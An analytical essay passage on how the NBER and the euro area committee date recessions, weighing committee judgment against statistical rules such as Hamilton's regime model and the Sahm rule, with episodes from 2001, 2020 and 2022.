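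The members defended the emphasis on output by noting that Burns and Mitchell had thought something close to gross national product would be the best single measure, if they had to choose one. The members also compared NBER's postwar dates with the turning points in GDP and employment. GDP had never turned very far from the official dates, whereas employment had turned ten months or more away from both the 1973 peak and the 1991 trough. They acknowledged that employment fitted better in some recessions, such as those that began in 1960 and 1969, and that later data revisions might have affected the comparison.

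The committee dated the start of the 2001 recession by employment and the end mostly by output, which made the recession eight months long. Dating both ends by employment would have made it almost two and a half years long, because payrolls kept falling until the summer of 2003. Dating both by GDP would have put the peak in the fourth quarter of 2000 and the trough in the third quarter of 2001.

*Recession Redefinition*, a post on the blog Angry Bear, compared the committee to a football team that scores by moving the goal line. A 2003 commentary from the University of West Georgia said the date would seem "ludicrous" to people who were still losing their jobs. CBS News reported that the timing surprised some economists and that Robert Hall, the committee's chair, denied any political motive.

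The committee was franker in its October 2003 memo. Hall and colleagues accepted that a recession could be defined by whether the economy was using less of its productive resources, either in total or as a share of what was available. They called both definitions "defensible" and conceded that under either one the recession might not be over. They rejected them because NBER had not dated earlier recessions that way. As late as March 2004, a blogger at the economics blog Econlib (2004) was asking whether the economy was still in recession, because the use of labor had not recovered.

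When GDP grew while employment fell, all of the growth came from higher productivity. Widespread automation could make output and employment diverge in the same way for much longer. A committee dating AI milestones should therefore decide in advance whether to follow output or employment.

The start date of the recession also became controversial. Gongloff (2004) reported in *Did recession begin in 2000?* that the committee was considering an earlier peak, possibly November 2000. That would have put the start of the recession before George W. Bush took office, and he was running for reelection in 2004. An NBER spokeswoman attributed the reconsideration to new data, including the monthly GDP estimates. Lakshman Achuthan of the Economic Cycle Research Institute, a private research firm, called the method a "complete break" with earlier practice and worried that it would neglect jobs.

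Without waiting for the committee, the White House argued that the recession had begun in the fourth quarter of 2000. History News Network's *So When Exactly Did the Recession Begin?* called this election-year manipulation but acknowledged that the committee was already considering a change. The committee kept March 2001, even though payrolls peaked in February in the revised figures.

### 2020: two months are enough

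There was much less to argue about in 2020. When the committee announced in June that activity had peaked in February, Jeffrey Frankel, by then a former member, wrote that the data led to the same conclusion as "looking out the window". The post is in his blog archive on NBER.

In June 2020 the committee's members did not yet know whether the downturn would last even the six months of the 1980 recession, the shortest until then. They decided that the fall in production and employment was large and widespread enough to count as a recession even if it turned out to be unusually brief, and the recession ended up lasting two months.

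The members in effect waived the duration criterion for the 2020 recession, which lasted two months, hardly "more than a few". This was sensible, since the alternative was to treat an unprecedented collapse as part of an expansion.

To place the peak in February, the committee needed evidence that activity had already fallen in March. Payroll employment had peaked in February, but paid furloughs and the early survey date hid much of the March collapse. The members therefore used evidence that they normally discount:

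- **Unemployment claims.** In 2001 and 2003 the committee had dismissed new claims for unemployment insurance as too noisy. In the weeks ending March 21 and March 28, 2020, they reached levels far beyond ordinary noise, and NBER explains that this pointed to a collapse in employment after the surveys.
- **The household survey.** The committee had also considered this survey noisier than the payroll count, but it had the advantage of leaving out furloughed workers. It showed employment flat from December to February and then falling steeply.
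- **Consumer spending.** Unlike in most recessions, spending accounted for a very large part of the fall in GDP between the last quarter of 2019 and the first quarter of 2020, and it had clearly peaked in February.

The committee used its discretion well here. It had a specific reason for each change, based on how the agencies collect the data or on what was falling. The extra evidence also supported the same month as payrolls and income, so the members could not have used it to get a different answer.

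The committee's choice of quarter is harder to reconcile with its earlier practice. It put the quarterly peak in the fourth quarter of 2019, the quarter before the one containing the monthly peak. Activity fell so sharply in March 2020 that GDP, GDI and household employment were all lower in the first quarter than in the previous one. Average payroll employment was higher, but the committee set it aside because of the furloughs.

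NBER described this as following a "long-standing policy" of choosing months and quarters separately. In July 2003, however, the committee had cited a rule that a turning point in the middle month of a quarter makes that quarter the quarterly turning point. The committee said NBER had followed the rule "without exception", and used it to help justify a trough in the fourth quarter of 2001, even though GDP had been lowest in the third. February is the middle month of the first quarter, so the 2020 decision broke the rule, and the announcement did not mention it.

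The committee also treated two unusual shocks differently, discounting the effects of September 11 but counting those of the pandemic in full. This is defensible because the attacks affected the choice of month within an existing recession, while the pandemic caused the whole downturn. But members who wanted to leave 2020 out of the chronology could have cited NBER's practice of discounting temporary movements with unusual causes.

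### 2022: two falling quarters and no recession

BEA first reported that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.9 percent in the second. By late August the revised figures were 1.6 and 0.6 percent, according to BEA's *GDP and the Economy* (2022). An annual rate is about four times the change over a quarter, so output had fallen by a little over half a percent over the two quarters.

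Most other evidence pointed to growth. The Washington Examiner's *GDP contracted at revised 0.6% rate in second quarter amid recession fears* reported that the average of GDP and GDI rose at a 0.4 percent rate in the second quarter, after an even smaller gain in the first. Consumer spending grew at a 1.6 percent rate in the second quarter, according to The Hill's *US economy shrunk at slower pace in second quarter, new estimate shows*, and unemployment was low. BEA (2022) listed inventories and housing among the main sources of the decline in GDP.

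The fall was not very widespread either. BEA's *GDP by Industry* (2022) shows that only 9 of 22 industry groups contributed to it in the second quarter. Private goods producers shrank at a 10.4 percent rate, while private services grew at a 2.0 percent rate. GDP then grew at a 2.6 percent rate in the third quarter, according to the business association NJBIA.

The argument over the word "recession" was largely political. Republicans pointed to the two quarters and claimed that the economy was in recession. Fox Business' *GDP shrank at revised 0.6% rate in second quarter* called the two quarters a "technical recession" and wrongly attributed the two-quarter definition to NBER. Frankel had argued the opposite in June, before the second-quarter figure was out, in an article called "No, the US is Not in Recession" (listed in his *Business Cycle Dating Committee*).

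The committee never ruled that there was no recession in 2022, because it does not comment on current conditions and uses formal announcements only to name turning points. In July 2022, Hall told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the committee had ever declined to declare a recession after two negative GDP readings. The only evidence of its view is that it has still not announced a peak. A committee for AI would need a better way to say that a milestone has not been reached, because people will probably claim that one has long before most experts agree.

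In September 2024 BEA revised its estimate of GDP in the second quarter of 2022 from a fall of 0.6 percent to a rise of 0.3 percent. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) concluded that the recession had been a "statistical illusion". The same revisions closed most of the gap between GDP and GDI. They also raised estimated GDI growth for 2023 from 0.4 to 1.7 percent (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

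Even these figures may not be final. BEA (2025) announced an annual update for that September that covered the 2022 quarters again, and BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) scheduled another update covering them. Under a rule like Kalshi's, which ignores later revisions, a contract would have paid out on the figures published in 2022 and stayed settled after revisions removed the second decline.

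### Could the committee have justified any answer?

If no indicator has a fixed weight, the committee's members can decide what they want to conclude and then justify it by emphasizing the series that support it. Even honest members could do this without noticing. Outsiders would also have trouble predicting the committee's decision.

The 2001 recession gives this objection considerable support. In November 2001 the committee could have cited rising income and the lack of two falling quarters as reasons to wait. In 2003 it could have cited employment to say the recession was continuing. Either decision would have fitted the published definition. Precedent limited the members somewhat, but they also decided which precedents mattered, as the rule about the middle month shows.

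The other two episodes give it less support. In 2020 the monthly indicators agreed on February, so different weights would hardly have changed the month. The members could not credibly have declared a recession in 2022, because they would have had to rely on GDP against the evidence of GDI, the labor market and consumer spending, and to call a fall of about half a percent significant. The criteria leave the committee much more discretion when major indicators disagree for a long time than when only one differs from the rest.

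The committee's decisions are also more regular than its lack of a formula suggests. It relied mainly on employment to date the peaks of 2001 and 2007, and it put output ahead of employment to date the troughs of 1991, 2001 and 2009. By 2010 an attentive outsider could have guessed how the committee would decide, even though it had never written the pattern down as a rule.

The committee has a strong case against the two-quarter rule. Besides the problem of tiny declines, it objects that quarterly data cannot date a month, that GDP needs checking against GDI, and that revisions can change the answer, as they did twice for 2001 and once for 2022. The rule would have identified the 2020 recession, since GDP fell in the first two quarters, but the second quarter had not ended when the committee announced the peak.

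However, this is only a case against one crude rule. The committee could avoid most of these problems by giving fixed weights to several monthly series. Romer and Romer want statistical measures to have a larger role, without eliminating judgment. Some judgment is worth keeping, since a strict minimum duration would have excluded the 2020 recession.

A new committee could reasonably combine a default rule with case-by-case judgment. Before its first case, it could publish which indicators take priority when they conflict, and then explain any departure in writing. The NBER committee already explains its decisions, but because it has published no default, readers cannot easily tell when it has made an exception.

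## Revised dates and statistical rules: how well the chronology holds up

NBER has made only a few small corrections to its dates, and formulas applied to the same economy find nearly the same recessions since the Second World War. Both results would be unlikely if the committee's judgment were poor, so they are good evidence for the list of recessions, though weaker evidence for the exact months.

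### The date revisions

NBER has revised its dates in two rounds. A 1961 volume by Geoffrey Moore included five small changes to interwar dates, three of which Wesley Mitchell had already mentioned in a 1951 book. In 1975 Victor Zarnowitz and Charlotte Boschan reported changes to four of the ten dates for 1948–70. Romer and Romer know of no other changes. The table lists the seven changes for which they give months.

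| Turning point | Old date | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | September 1921 | July 1921 | 2 months earlier |
| Trough | December 1927 | November 1927 | 1 month earlier |
| Trough | May 1938 | June 1938 | 1 month later |
| Trough | August 1954 | May 1954 | 3 months earlier |
| Peak | July 1957 | August 1957 | 1 month later |
| Peak | May 1960 | April 1960 | 1 month earlier |
| Peak | November 1969 | December 1969 | 1 month later |

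None of these changes added or removed a recession. The 1938 change followed data revisions. Burns and Mitchell had chosen May because industrial production, income payments and an index of consumer spending were all lowest in that month. The agencies then revised their figures, which moved the low in income payments to June and the low in consumer spending to July. In 1946 Burns and Mitchell wrote that they would pick June if they were starting again. The 1975 changes were probably made because the researchers were looking at different series by then.

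The committee has not changed any of its dates since 1978, although NBER says it would change one it concluded was incorrect. The lack of revisions could mean that the dates are right or that nobody has looked hard for mistakes. Romer and Romer wrote in 2019 that NBER had not seriously considered revisions in more than 40 years. That is a little too strong, since the committee considered an earlier peak for the 2001 recession and reaffirmed the December 2007 peak in 2010. But they are right that NBER's last general review was in 1975.

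### Why the oldest dates are not comparable

The evidence behind the dates has changed much more than the dates themselves. For the years before the Great Depression, the NBER used indexes alongside Willard Thorp's narrative accounts. Romer and Romer think the most important indexes were probably one compiled by AT&T and another based on bank clearings. Both were detrended, meaning their compilers had removed long-run growth and kept only the ups and downs around it.

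Detrending makes recessions look longer. If activity normally grows by 3 percent a year and its growth slows to 1 percent, activity is still rising but a detrended index is already falling, so the index peaks too early by the modern standard. After activity reaches its low point, the index keeps falling until growth is back above 3 percent, so its trough comes too late.

From the Depression to the 1970s, NBER researchers used a changing list of indicators that were not detrended. Many were nominal, or not adjusted for inflation, so when prices rose quickly, the dollar value of sales could grow while the quantity sold fell. Solomon Fabricant raised the problem in 1972 and used only inflation-adjusted, or real, series to argue that a recession had begun in 1969. Zarnowitz and Moore still included seven nominal series among the nineteen they used to date the recession of 1973–75, but they gave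 the real series decisive weight where the two kinds disagreed. An index of eleven real series peaked in November 1973, the month they chose. The unemployment rate lost its role at about the same time, after a government publication reclassified it in 1975 as an indicator that lags behind the economy. The committee has used only real series since 1978.

Romer and Romer conclude that the dates before the Depression are "not remotely comparable" to the modern ones. In *Remeasuring Business Cycles* (Romer, 1994), Christina Romer had tested how much this matters by devising a simple algorithm that closely reproduced NBER's postwar dates and applying it to data for 1884 to 1940. The new dates differed systematically from the official ones and cast doubt on the common view that recessions have become shorter.

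The economist Joseph Davis redated the cycles using an annual index of industrial production that he had built for 1790–1915. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Dating Recessions* (2022), his dates alter 21 of the 29 cycles in the older chronology derived from Thorp's work. Eight of the cycles disappear, and the other 13 get shorter. The "Long Depression," previously dated from 1873 to 1878, ends in 1875. Some of the eight missing recessions may have been real, because an annual index can miss a short recession and industrial production covers only part of the economy. But changes this large make the official dates unreliable for comparing the length of recessions before and after 1929.

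Romer and Romer suggest that NBER either redo the early dates, which would practically mean starting again, or present them separately with a clear warning. They would put the dividing line at the start of the Depression in August 1929, because the later data are good enough to support roughly comparable dates.

### Whether to reopen the modern dates

Romer and Romer also want NBER to review the dates since 1929. They argue that recession dates are estimates, like GDP, and that since nobody objects when the government corrects past GDP figures, NBER should be equally willing to correct dates that depend on them. Burns and Mitchell expected their successors to make such corrections. The criteria have also changed enough since the 1940s that even the postwar dates are not fully consistent. For the years since 1948, Romer and Romer expect a review to shift some months slightly but not to add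 or remove any recessions.

This last expectation is also a reason to leave the dates alone. Moving a peak by a month or two would make little difference to most research, but each change would leave older and newer studies using different dates. Jeffrey Frankel also cited the risk of confusion when he defended the committee's slowness. Reopening dates could also invite political pressure, as the dispute over an earlier start for the 2001 recession showed.

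Romer and Romer have the better argument about accuracy. Reviewing the dates on a fixed schedule would address most of the worry about pressure, because nobody could suspect the committee of choosing when to review them. NBER could keep the original dates on record so that readers can see what changed. If a body's rulings also settled forecasts, it could announce beforehand that the first published date will settle them, and still correct the record for researchers later.

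### Defining recessions by slack

Romer and Romer's largest proposal is to define a recession as a large and rapid rise in slack, which is the shortfall of output from its normal level. NBER's current definition covers declines in economic activity whether they happen because the normal level itself is falling, because output is dropping below it, or both.

In the modern United States, the two definitions identify almost the same episodes, because normal output has grown at a fairly steady, moderate rate and activity has fallen only when slack rose quickly. The definitions can differ a lot where normal growth is slow. Japan's normal output grew by an estimated 0.8 percent a year after 2012, so ordinary fluctuations were enough to make growth negative. Romer and Romer count four episodes there between 2012 and 2018 that look like possible recessions based on falling GDP. Unemployment drifted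 down throughout, and only a sharp drop in the second quarter of 2014 stands out. They find similar doubtful episodes in France, Germany and Italy.

A definition based on slack might also remove the 1945 US recession from the list, which NBER dates from February to October. When the Second World War ended, GDP fell by 1.0 percent in 1945 and 12.3 percent in 1946, but unemployment rose only from 1.1 percent in early 1945 to 4.0 percent a year later, with most of the increase in a single month. Many women left the labor force, and factories built for war production could not immediately make what consumers wanted, so it is unclear how much of the economy's usable capacity was idle.

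Under the new definition, it would matter less whether the committee follows output or employment. The two can grow at different rates for years, whereas slack in production and slack in the labor market usually rise and fall together. The definition's main weakness is that nobody can observe normal output or the normal unemployment rate, so Romer and Romer use estimates from the Congressional Budget Office. In an economy where machines were replacing many workers, the estimators would have to decide how much of the lost employment was slack and how much was the new normal, which is close to the question a dating committee would be trying to answer.

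### How the two-regime model works

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton published a statistical model that can classify quarters as recession or expansion without anyone having to judge each recession individually. The simplest version uses only GDP growth.

The model assumes that the economy is always in one of two regimes. Quarterly growth follows a bell curve in each regime, with different averages but the same spread. The chance of switching regimes in the next quarter depends only on the current regime, a pattern that statisticians call a Markov chain. The model therefore has five unknown numbers: two averages, one spread and two probabilities of staying in the same regime. A computer finds the values that make the actual history of GDP growth most probable, without using NBER's dates or any requirement that one regime be a recession.

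Romer and Romer estimated the model on US data from 1947 to 2019. Growth averaged −1.6 percent (at an annual rate) in one regime and 3.9 percent in the other. The economy spent 14 percent of the time in the low regime and stayed there for an average of 3.3 quarters each time. The two regimes therefore closely resemble recessions and expansions.

With these values, anyone can work out how likely it is that the economy is in a recession. The method is Bayes' rule, which combines the probability before seeing a figure (the prior) with how well the figure fits each regime:

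probability of recession = (prior × *R*) ÷ (prior × *R* + (1 − prior) × *E*)

*R* and *E* are the heights of the recession and expansion curves at the observed growth rate. The following example uses Romer and Romer's averages and an assumed standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points for both curves.

1. Before any data arrive, the prior is 14 percent.
2. GDP falls at an annual rate of 2 percent. Such a figure is about 4.1 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, which raises the probability to about 40 percent.
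3. The economy may change regime before the next quarter. An average stay of 3.3 quarters means that a recession has about a 70 percent chance of continuing. For the economy to spend 14 percent of its time in recession, an expansion must have about a 5 percent chance of ending. The prior for the second quarter is therefore 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 31 percent.
4. GDP falls at a 2 percent rate again, and the probability rises to about 65 percent.

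The second figure also changes the estimate for the first quarter, since recessions tend to last. The probability that the economy was already in recession in the first quarter rises from 40 to 65 percent. If GDP had grown at a 4 percent rate in the second quarter, that probability would have dropped to about 26 percent. Statisticians call this use of later data "smoothing." The committee does something similar when it waits to see whether a decline continues.

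The example also shows that the two-quarter rule is informative but not sufficient. A second quarter of decline is evidence of a recession, but two declines at an annual rate of 0.1 percent, which satisfy the rule, would raise the probability only to about 30 percent. The figures published in August 2022, declines of 1.6 and 0.6 percent, give about 46 percent by the same method. Adding the next quarter's growth of 2.6 percent lowers the probability for that quarter to about 22 percent. Based on GDP alone, a recession would have looked uncertain in the summer of 2022 and unlikely by the autumn.

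Chauvet and Hamilton (2005), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, showed that a single quarter's GDP growth is weak evidence of whether the economy is in recession. They sorted 229 quarters by NBER's dates and found that GDP had grown in 15 of the 45 recession quarters. They then estimated the distributions of growth in recessions and expansions directly from these quarters, without assuming a bell shape. By this estimate, a single quarter's growth had to be below −3.4 percent for a recession to be more likely than not, while two consecutive quarters at −1.8 percent were enough to reach the same threshold.

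### Where the model and the dates differ

With smoothing and fully revised data, Chauvet and Hamilton's version dates the start of the 1980 recession three quarters earlier than NBER does. For every other postwar recession up to 2001, its start and end dates are within one quarter of NBER's. Romer and Romer found an even closer match when they averaged the results for GDP, employment and unemployment.

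To look for dates that NBER might reconsider, Romer and Romer also estimated a separate version from two measures of slack: the gap between actual and potential GDP, and the gap between actual and normal unemployment. They then compared the results with other series, such as employment, hours and the income-side measure of output. Four recessions stood out, all because of their start dates. In the table, NBER's first recession quarter is the quarter after its quarterly peak.

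| Recession | NBER's first recession quarter | Probability of recession in the model | Other series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–09 | First quarter of 2008 | 21 percent, then 43 percent in the second quarter | Weaken the case for the first quarter, strengthen it for the second |
| 2001 | Second quarter of 2001 | 32 percent | Support NBER's date |
| 1973–75 | First quarter of 1974 | 50 percent, and 50 percent in the second quarter | Weaken the case for the first quarter |
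| 1990–91 | Fourth quarter of 1990 | 72 percent, after 47 percent in the third quarter | Favor starting one quarter earlier |

The largest disagreement is over early 2008. Unemployment rose only slightly relative to its normal rate in the first quarter, and the GDP gap hardly changed in the second. By the third quarter the probability of recession was 91 percent. These results clearly show a severe recession, but one could reasonably date its start three or even six months later than the committee did.

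The model performs less well in the 1930s. NBER puts the trough of the Depression in March 1933, but the economy had recovered strongly in late 1932 before falling again, and Romer and Romer's estimates point to a trough in the third quarter of 1932. The early NBER researchers knew about this double dip and chose the later low under one of their rules. The disagreement is about how to treat a failed recovery, so more data would not settle it.

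### How the formulas performed in real time

Most of these results benefit from hindsight, because the researchers had decades of revised data. To find out what a formula could have shown at the time, they have to rerun it on the figures as first published. Chauvet and Hamilton did this with the Philadelphia Fed's archive of old GDP releases. The results were noticeably less reliable, so they recommended waiting for one more quarter of data. They declare a recession when its probability passes 65 percent and declare it over when the probability falls below 35 percent.

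In this simulation, the formula's announcements usually came within a quarter of the committee's. They came one quarter later for the start of the 2001 recession and the end of the 1990–91 recession, and one quarter earlier for the start of the 1990–91 recession and the end of the 1980 recession. They came two quarters earlier for the start of the 1980 recession and a year earlier for the end of the 2001 recession.

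The economists Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger developed a monthly method for dating recessions. For *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods* (Chauvet and Piger, 2005), they assembled unrevised figures for employment, industrial production, manufacturing and trade sales, and personal income. Their model splits each series into a business cycle shared by all four and movements specific to that series. The shared part grows at a different average rate in recessions than in expansions, as GDP does in the simpler model. The rule declares a recession after the probability of one has been above 80 percent for three consecutive months, and dates its start to the first month of that episode with a probability above 50 percent. It declares the recession over after three consecutive months below 20 percent.

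The recession of 2007–09 tested both methods in real time, because Hamilton had been posting his GDP index on the blog Econbrowser since 2005 and Piger had been posting monthly probabilities since 2006. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton 2010) reports the results.

| Method | Start of the recession | When announced | End of the recession | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee | After the December 2007 peak | December 2008 | June 2009 | September 2010 |
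| Hamilton's GDP index | Fourth quarter of 2007 | January 2009 | Second quarter of 2009 | April 2010 |
| Chauvet–Piger rule | February 2008 | January 2009 | Recovery from July 2009 | January 2010 |

The Chauvet–Piger rule recognized the recession one month after the committee did and the recovery eight months before it. (Piger missed the January 2009 posting because of a holiday, but the rule would have identified the recession that month.) The rule dated the start of the recession one month later than the committee did and gave the same date for the recovery. Hamilton's index gave an end date in the same month that the committee said it would be "premature" to name one, and the committee later chose the same quarter as the index.

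Neither method was much use as an early warning. Hamilton's index stood at 46.9 percent in October 2008, after the financial crisis had become obvious. The Chauvet–Piger probability for the latest month reached 99.2 percent with the September data, then dropped to 16.1 percent with the October data because industrial production and income had picked up. Anyone who trusted the newest figure would have thought the recession might be over, when some of its worst months were still to come. The three-month requirement protected the rule from this mistake but made it somewhat slower.

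Other versions were faster. In April 2008, eight months before the committee's announcement, Chauvet used payroll data to announce that a recession had begun in December 2007. A related version that used the household survey would not have given that signal until August. Hamilton also described a model by Jeremy Nalewaik that used GDI as well as GDP and gave a strong recession signal by September 2008, but he found it less reliable than GDP alone for some earlier recessions. An official body would have had to choose an indicator beforehand, which is harder than finding one that worked after the event.

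Attempts to predict recessions have gone worse. Years before they joined the committee, James Stock and Mark Watson published a monthly index that fitted past recessions very well. The version that forecast six months ahead never gave a probability above 50 percent for the recession of 1990–91. It relied partly on a gap between two interest rates that had widened before earlier recessions but barely moved before this one. A later model by Jonathan Wright, based on interest rates, put the chance of a recession within a year at only 10 percent in August 2008, eight months into a recession.

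Hamilton argues that a formula fixed beforehand would be faster, help explain what a recession is, and protect the process from charges of partisanship, though he does not propose replacing the committee. He cites the recession that ended in March 1991. The committee did not announce its end until the month after the 1992 presidential election. The real-time record supports using a formula alongside the committee, especially for troughs, where the committee is slowest.

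### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

The best-known formula is much simpler. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 so that the government could start stimulus payments automatically. The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If the latest average is at least half a percentage point higher, the economy is probably in a recession. The reasoning is that once unemployment has risen that much, it usually keeps rising.

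According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, the Sahm rule triggered by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It triggered too early in December 1959 and October 1969, then again once those recessions had begun. In November 1976 it triggered without a recession.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession again in July 2024, when unemployment rose to 4.3 percent, Reason magazine reported. Sahm herself did not believe it. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) quotes her as saying on August 2 that "this time really could be different". According to investingLive (2024), she pointed to growing household incomes and resilient spending, and thought that unusual swings in labor supply after the pandemic might have distorted the rule. If many people start looking for work at once, unemployment can rise even though employers are not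 cutting jobs.

She was right. The committee has announced no peak, and WTOP News' *Recession 2026* (2026) described the economy as still expanding in early June 2026, almost two years after the signal. The indicator reached 0.43 points in November 2025, again close to its threshold, according to the Moody's economists cited in Magyar Hírlap's *Nő a munkanélküliség, nő a recesszió esélye* (2025). EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reported it back at zero by December 3, 2026. The committee could still date a recession to 2024, but it has never taken more than a year to announce a peak.

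The signal was also very close to the threshold. The encyclopedia article *Sahm rule* gives the July 2024 value as 0.53 points, but mentions that the commentator Mike Shedlock got 0.49 using unrounded unemployment rates. Rounding would therefore have decided whether a stimulus program tied to the rule started. Fixed rules remove discretion when they are applied, but somebody still has to choose the threshold and the rounding. In 2024, the rule's own inventor thought its result needed to be overruled.

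The rule is still reasonable for its original purpose, since an occasional unnecessary payment may be acceptable if it allows early action. But it would be a poor substitute for the committee. It does not identify the month a recession began, and it cannot date the end because unemployment often keeps rising after a trough.

### Recessions as a distinct state

The two-regime model gives evidence that expansions and contractions are distinct, not two sides of an arbitrary line that NBER drew through smoothly varying growth. Its estimates separated a common regime of solid growth from a rare, short one in which output shrinks. They could instead have separated very fast growth from normal growth, or normal growth from slightly slower growth, with the economy spending half its time in each. Romer and Romer found the same split between common growth and rare contraction using employment and using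 unemployment, and again using data for 1929–46. Hamilton concludes that the division into expansions and contractions is "not just an artifact" of the committee.

The evidence is limited because the model assumes two regimes. Chauvet and Hamilton tested whether their monthly model needed a second regime and reported only "some evidence" that it did. Hamilton has also used a model of unemployment with three regimes, for normal growth, mild recession and severe recession. It is safer to say that recessions are unusually distinct episodes than that the economy has exactly two states.

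The method also depends on repetition, because it estimates what a recession looks like and how long it lasts from eleven postwar recessions, each followed by a recovery. Researchers could not fit such a model to an AI milestone that happens only once. They could still look for a break in the trend of some series, but they would have no earlier cases to check the result against.

### Why agreement does not prove each date

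The formulas and the committee rely on much of the same data, including GDP, employment, income, sales and industrial production, so they are not independent checks on each other. If a government agency has misjudged output in some quarter, both may be wrong in the same way.

The researchers also knew the official dates when they designed their methods. Christina Romer built her 1994 algorithm to match the postwar dates, and Stock and Watson defined recessions in their index to mimic NBER's. Hamilton's basic model does not use the dates in its estimates, so its agreement with them is more impressive. But economists have tried many models and indicators, and they had reason to prefer those that reproduced the accepted recessions.

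Even a perfect match with a quarterly model could not confirm that the economy peaked in December 2007 rather than November. Near a turning point, such a model's recession probabilities are often close to 50 percent, and they change with the data. In January 2009 Hamilton's index put the start of the recession in the fourth quarter of 2007. Romer and Romer's slack-based version, estimated ten years later from revised figures, put the probability of a recession in that quarter at only 3 percent. The committee's date lies between the start given by Hamilton's index and the one favored by the later estimates, so the committee would still have had to choose a date if it had used a formula.

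## Two other dating bodies: the euro area committee and the Anthropocene Working Group

The committee's good record may depend on advantages that no new body would have, such as NBER's long history or the fact that recessions recur. Two other dating bodies help show how much these advantages matter. The euro area committee has dated recessions since 2003, using its own version of NBER's definition. The Anthropocene Working Group spent almost 15 years preparing the case that human activity had begun a new geological epoch, a change that could happen only once. Geologists rejected its proposal in 2024.

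### A European copy

The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists in Europe, set up its dating committee on the initiative of Lucrezia Reichlin, who became the first chair. The founding statement, CEPR's *Business Cycle Dating Committee of the Centre for Economic Policy Research* (2003), names eight members. Their job was to date recessions and expansions in the 11 original euro countries plus Greece for 1970–98, and in the whole euro area from 1999. The committee is now called the Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee.

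The members openly borrowed NBER's definition, but they made four changes to suit a group of countries with uneven statistics:

- They date turning points to the quarter, because the most reliable European figures were quarterly.
- They treat real GDP as the main measure of activity. They also look at employment, investment, industrial production and consumption, and like the NBER's members they use no fixed weights.
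- Their definition includes the two-quarter pattern as a typical sign. A recession is "usually visible" in two or more consecutive quarters of falling GDP, employment and other measures, but it doesn't have to be.
- Until 2012, they required similar developments in most of the countries.

In practice they rely on GDP less than this suggests. In their founding statement, they dated three recessions, with peaks in 1974, 1980 and 1992. During the second, GDP stagnated for almost three years and was higher at the end than at the beginning. The members still called it a recession because employment and investment fell sharply. *Dating the Euro Area Business Cycle*, an evaluation of the CEPR dates, likewise found that the dates do not fully match rules based only on GDP and agree better with a common movement estimated from several series.

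The euro area committee dropped the country requirement in October 2012. It explained the change in a methodological note and published a companion paper by Binnur Balkan on how the new rule would have affected its earlier findings. In November 2012 it announced a peak in the third quarter of 2011, which was not a peak for Germany, the area's largest economy, so a critic could say that the members changed the rule to fit the case. But they were more open than the NBER committee was in 2020, when it broke its rule about the middle month of a quarter without mentioning it.

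A single country can still distort the euro area total. In September 2025 the euro area committee's members warned that Ireland's national accounts, which are volatile and often have little to do with activity inside Ireland, affect the figures for the whole area. Excluding Ireland makes those figures steadier but also lowers average growth.

Since 2019 CEPR has run the dating committee jointly with the Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN), whose members are 24 central banks and the European Commission's economics department. EABCN's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists five researchers on the committee, chaired by Evi Pappa of Universidad Carlos III in Madrid. Unlike the NBER's members, they serve overlapping terms; John Fernald's ran from 2019 to the end of 2025. The dating work is officially independent of EABCN, although the network's scientific chair and vice-chair help choose the committee's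 members. A European Central Bank official chairs the network's steering committee, so central banks are closer to the process than any government body is to the NBER's.

### A recession that might only have paused

The euro area had two recessions in the years after 2007. The first ran from a peak in the first quarter of 2008 to a trough in the second quarter of 2009. Output then grew by 4 percent, but it was still about 2 percent below its 2008 level when it turned down again after the third quarter of 2011.

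When the euro area committee announced this second peak in November 2012, it also published the odds that later data revisions would leave the date unchanged, estimated from the size of past revisions. According to *Dating the European Double Dip*, a review by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the committee saw a 75 percent chance that GDP would still show a peak in the same quarter three years later. It saw only about a 5 percent chance that revisions would lift GDP in the second quarter of 2012 above its level at the peak. The committee was therefore much surer that output had fallen than of when the fall began, though the date has held so far.

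GDP started growing again slightly in the second quarter of 2013, but on October 9 the euro area committee decided that it was too early to call the recession over. Its chair explained in *Is the euro area out of recession?* (Weil 2013) that the recovery was neither long nor strong enough. He denied that the members were pessimistic about 2014 or were waiting for a second quarter of growth.

Philippe Weil also had a precedent for caution. Between 2001 and 2003, the published figures showed several isolated quarters of falling GDP. The euro area committee declined to declare a recession and described the period as a prolonged pause in growth. Later revisions erased the declines, so the committee might have had to withdraw a recession declaration made in 2003.

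By June 2014, euro area GDP had been rising for a year, but by less than 1 percent in total, and the labor market had hardly changed. The Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee said that if growth had been stronger, it would probably have declared a trough, most likely in the first quarter of 2013. Instead, it suggested that the euro area might be in a prolonged pause in the recession.

A column on VoxEU (2014), CEPR's policy site, explained this reasoning. If output had started to fall again within a few quarters, the members would have considered it a continuation of the same recession. The NBER committee applied the same test in 2010, but by then US output was already about 3 percent above its low. The column also pointed out that calls for government intervention are stronger during a recession. Waiting was therefore not neutral, because it left the recession label in place.

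On October 1, 2015, the Euro Area Business Cycle Dating Committee (2015) dated the trough to the first quarter of 2013, the quarter it had considered most likely in June 2014. The recession had lasted six quarters and was mild, reducing output by 1.5 percent. Journalists who used two quarters of growth as their test had already dated the start of the expansion to about then, but they could not know from that test that such a weak recovery would last.

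### Slower than the original

The next table gives the lags for the six turning points that the euro area committee has announced since its founding statement. The announcement dates come from EABCN's *European data sources*, and each lag runs from the last month of the turning point's quarter. The last column shows the NBER committee's lag for the corresponding US turning point.

| Euro area turning point | Type | Announcement | Lag (months) | US lag (months) |
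|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2008 | Peak | March 31, 2009 | 12 | 12 |
| Second quarter of 2009 | Trough | October 4, 2010 | 16 | 15 |
| Third quarter of 2011 | Peak | November 15, 2012 | 14 | No US recession |
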